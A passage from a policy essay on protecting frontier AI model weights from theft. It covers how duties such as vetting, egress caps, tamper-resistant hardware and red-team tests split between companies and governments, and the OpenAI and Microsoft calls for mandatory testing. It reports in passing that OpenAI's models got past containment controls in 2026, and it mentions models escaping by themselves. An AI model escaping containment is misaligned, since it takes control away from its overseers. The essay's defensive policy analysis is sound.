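| Limits on who can reach the weights | Company | It knows which staff need access and can change permissions at once |
| Caps on data leaving its servers | Company | The caps have to fit its network and normal work |
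| Vetting of staff | Both | The company knows which jobs are sensitive; agencies can check for links to foreign intelligence |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Both | The state holds restricted technology and can fund research; companies know what the hardware must do |
| Tests that imitate state attackers | Both | Agencies know the attackers' methods; only the company can repair its systems |
| Counterintelligence | State | Only the state can legally put foreign agents under surveillance and arrest them |

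A regulator can still set rules for the first two, even though they are left to the company. It can require limits on access and check them fairly easily. It should be more careful with caps on outgoing data, because Mitch and colleagues found that existing standards do not cover them. They recommend pilot programmes, with interim guidance until experts agree on best practice. Companies can start with software that slows outgoing data when it detects a suspicious transfer, and enforce the limit in hardware at higher Security Levels.

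Vetting should be a joint decision because too much of it also causes harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can slow research, put off talented recruits and create single points of failure. For example, if only one engineer has the clearance to fix an essential system, nobody can fix it while that engineer is on holiday.

The case for public funding is strongest for hardware. One proposal is a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and does all the model's calculations internally. Outsiders could send it questions and receive answers, but the device would have no command for copying the weights. The workshop experts scored it at 35.54 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, so they thought it valuable but either laborious or already being worked on by others. Confidential computing is closer to use, but current projects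 focus on running finished models. Training is just as sensitive because it exposes the developer's data, methods and unfinished copies of the model.

When an agreement makes both the agency and the company responsible for a job, each may blame the other for failures unless the agreement divides the job further. In vetting, the agency should be responsible for the accuracy of its checks, and the company for deciding who gets access. In a test attack, the agency should be responsible for any damage its team causes, and the company for fixing, by a set date, the weaknesses the attack exposes.

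This division would change with the Security Level. Commercial testers can imitate criminals well enough for SL3, so a government with few red teams should save its own teams for developers that are trying to defend against state attackers.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft now ask for

Large AI developers have become more willing to accept binding rules. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before release, although officials would not be able to block a release.

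OpenAI's models got past controls meant to contain them more than once in 2026, and the company now cites its investigations as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it will be difficult to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. A government adopting this idea could also require an argument that the weights are safe from theft, and ask its own red team to look for flaws in that argument.

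On 21 October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* went further, calling on governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and even users to secure the systems they control. This is a fairly pure form of compliance delegation, although OpenAI also wants governments to strengthen public institutions and help modernise cyber defences. In September, the company had committed $1 billion to help operators of essential American services defend themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That money should help hospitals and power companies, but it doesn't pay for securing OpenAI's own model weights.

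In December, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would draw on industry's expertise but keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. Independent assessors would also examine models, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

Under Microsoft's proposal, companies would have to report defined critical incidents, but would get legal protection when they share near misses and warning signs. This would work well for model theft. A stolen model clearly belongs in the compulsory category, while a company is more likely to share a warning sign, such as an engineer receiving a strange job offer from abroad, if the report can't lead to a fine.

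Microsoft also wants suppliers of computing power to check who is buying very large amounts of it and who ultimately controls the purchase. These checks could make a stolen model less useful to a criminal group, which would probably need to rent powerful computers to run it at scale. They would do little to stop a state with its own data centres.

Both companies have a stake in these rules, since the fixed costs of compliance burden them less than they burden new competitors. Their support still weakens the objection that frontier developers could not tolerate binding requirements. But it does not show that they would accept the specific requirements needed to stop a foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's executive summary focuses on testing, misuse and human control, and does not discuss the theft of weights.

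Legislators could add protection against theft without starting from scratch. Isolated networks, caps on outgoing data and reliable records of who did what can help stop both a thief from taking a model out of a data centre and the model from getting out by itself. The European code of practice already covers both dangers. An American law prompted by models that escaped their tests could do the same, provided its inspectors also check the defences against human intruders.
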